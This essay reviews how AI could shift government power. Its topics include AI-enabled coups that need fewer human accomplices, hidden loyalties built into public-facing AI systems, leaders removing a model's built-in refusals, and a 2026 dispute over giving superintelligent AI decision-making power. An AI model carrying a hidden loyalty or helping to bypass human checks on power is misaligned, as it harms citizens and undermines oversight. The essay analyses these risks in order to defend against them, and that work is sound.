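Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to depend less on their staff as AI takes over their work. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that this could make it easier to seize power. In the past, people who seized power needed soldiers to obey them and officials to keep the state running. A leader with enough loyal AI systems would need far fewer accomplices. Davidson and his colleagues also fear that somebody could build a hidden loyalty into a system that appears to serve the public, or that a small group could gain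 sole access to the most capable models.

An unlawful order is much more likely to be exposed when many people must carry it out. Suppose 200 officials must act on such an order, and each has a 2 per cent chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one exposes it is 98 per cent. If software replaces all but ten of them, the chance falls to 18 per cent. It could fall further if the leader chose those ten for their loyalty.

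Human officials are an unreliable check, however. They ran the Robodebt scheme and pursued innocent Dutch parents for years. Developers could also train AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, as Davidson and colleagues recommend. The Pentagon dispute shows how a government may react when a supplier sets its own limits. If a legislature wrote the refusals into law and independent auditors tested them, they would not let a company overrule elected leaders. But a leader who controlled the model might still be able to remove the refusals.

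Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that people who lost one kind of power could often use another to resist. When the rich captured a government, for example, the threat of unrest could restore some balance. AI might weaken several of these defences at once, partly by making surveillance cheaper.

A legislature could see whether the check is weakening by counting how many people must act before the government can stop someone's benefits, open a file on a citizen or use force. A falling number would be a warning even if nobody had yet abused the change. Reversing the decline would be hard, because the leader who gained from it would usually have to agree, so it would be easier to set a minimum number of human approvals in law beforehand.

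### A state that is too strong or too weak

In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults on a wide range of mental tasks. They fear that a government could become either too weak or too powerful.

"AGI, Governments, and Free Societies" builds on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea of a "narrow corridor", in which people are free only where the state is strong enough to enforce the law and society is strong enough to restrain the state. The paper argues that AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. The state could become a "despotic Leviathan" that uses AGI to watch and control its people, or an "absent Leviathan" that loses its authority because companies or other groups also have AGI and no longer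 have to obey it. The second danger resembles Vaintrob's fear that regulators will fall behind the companies they oversee.

A remedy for one danger can worsen the other. A ban on combining tax and police records would limit surveillance, but might also help a fraudulent company with good software escape detection. Bullock and colleagues therefore recommend technologies that protect privacy while officials use data, human oversight, and rules that governments can adapt as AI changes. A government cannot use the corridor metaphor to measure how close it is to either edge. Two rough signs of its position are whether it still obeys courts that rule against it and whether large companies still obey regulators.

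### The argument over superintelligent AI

In November 2026 the leaders of AI companies argued publicly about whether people should ever give decision-making power to superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than any person. Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand over this power and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued for keeping people in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

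Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He said AI should stay subject to democratic processes and distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

Amodei's distinction between performing a task and governing is clear for a car but less so for a benefits office. Deciding one claim is a task, but a system that decides a million claims also settles what counts as a good reason for leaving a job, which comes close to governing. Ilves and colleagues would let agents decide ordinary cases while officials set the goals, so their proposal could count as either. A legislature could make the distinction more precise by asking whether a system applies an existing rule or in effect makes a new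 one.

### Whether cheap analysis spreads power

AI could also give more influence to people who have never been able to afford analysts. Some evidence for this comes from San Francisco's search for obsolete reports, the court cases that Germans without lawyers brought with the help of chatbots, and Taiwan's online consultation on fake advertisements.

Small institutions may gain even if large ones have the same tools. Suppose a parliamentary committee has four analysts, with 80 working days a month between them, and a proper review of a bill takes 30 of those days. They can finish reviewing two of the eight bills that arrive each month. If AI cuts a review to ten days, they can review all eight. The ministry that wrote the bills may have 200 analysts, but the committee needs only enough capacity to find the flaws. It would lose the gain if the ministry used AI to write bills three times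 as long.

Finding a problem is of little use without the power to act on it. Bullock and colleagues describe a field evaluation of a model that identified fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the tax department followed up slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear process. Likewise, a German claimant who uses a chatbot still needs a court to rule in her favour.

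A minister could also use a chatbot to question her civil servants' briefings. Tang emperors bypassed their officials for a similar reason and came to depend on the eunuchs instead. She would be safer comparing the chatbot's answers with the briefings than replacing the briefings with the chatbot.

The examples show that AI can help people take part in decisions, but not that power has shifted towards them overall. Researchers could test whether it has by comparing how often small committees amended government bills, and how often claimants without lawyers won their cases, before and after AI tools became common.

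### Contracts, records and open models

A contract can state which uses the supplier forbids, how much notice it must give before changing its rules, and how long it must keep supplying the model after a dispute. If governments published these terms, legislators could object to them. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that all of his department's AI contracts include an "any lawful use" clause. Such a clause removes a supplier's contractual limits but doesn't change the behaviour the model learned in training.

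Records of what an AI tool received, retrieved and left out would help most with slanted briefings, but only if someone independent can read them. The German ministry's reply about Wildberger's prompts suggests that a government can easily treat such records as private.

The right to switch supplier is of little use if switching takes too long. Suppose an agency uses a model for 40 kinds of decision, and officials must decide 1,000 old cases of each kind by hand to test a replacement. At 20 minutes a case, this takes about 13,000 hours, or a year's work for eight people. If the agency has the answers from earlier audits, it can test the new model on the same cases in days. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also recommend building public systems so that several models can run side by side through a common interface. An agency could then compare their answers routinely and would have an alternative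 in place if a dispute began.

Open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download and run, give governments more independence. The developer cannot withdraw a copy that a government already has, and the government can retrain it to follow different rules. Switzerland's GovGPT, an assistant for officials, is based on an open-weight model from Meta. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues note that a government using such a model still needs scarce computer chips, that commercial suppliers offer better support, and that somebody must still decide whose values the model should follow.

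An open-weight model protects a government from its supplier, but it also lets a leader remove any refusals the supplier built in. A country worried about both suppliers and its own leaders could run such a model but require approval from a court or an independent auditor before anyone changed the model's rules.
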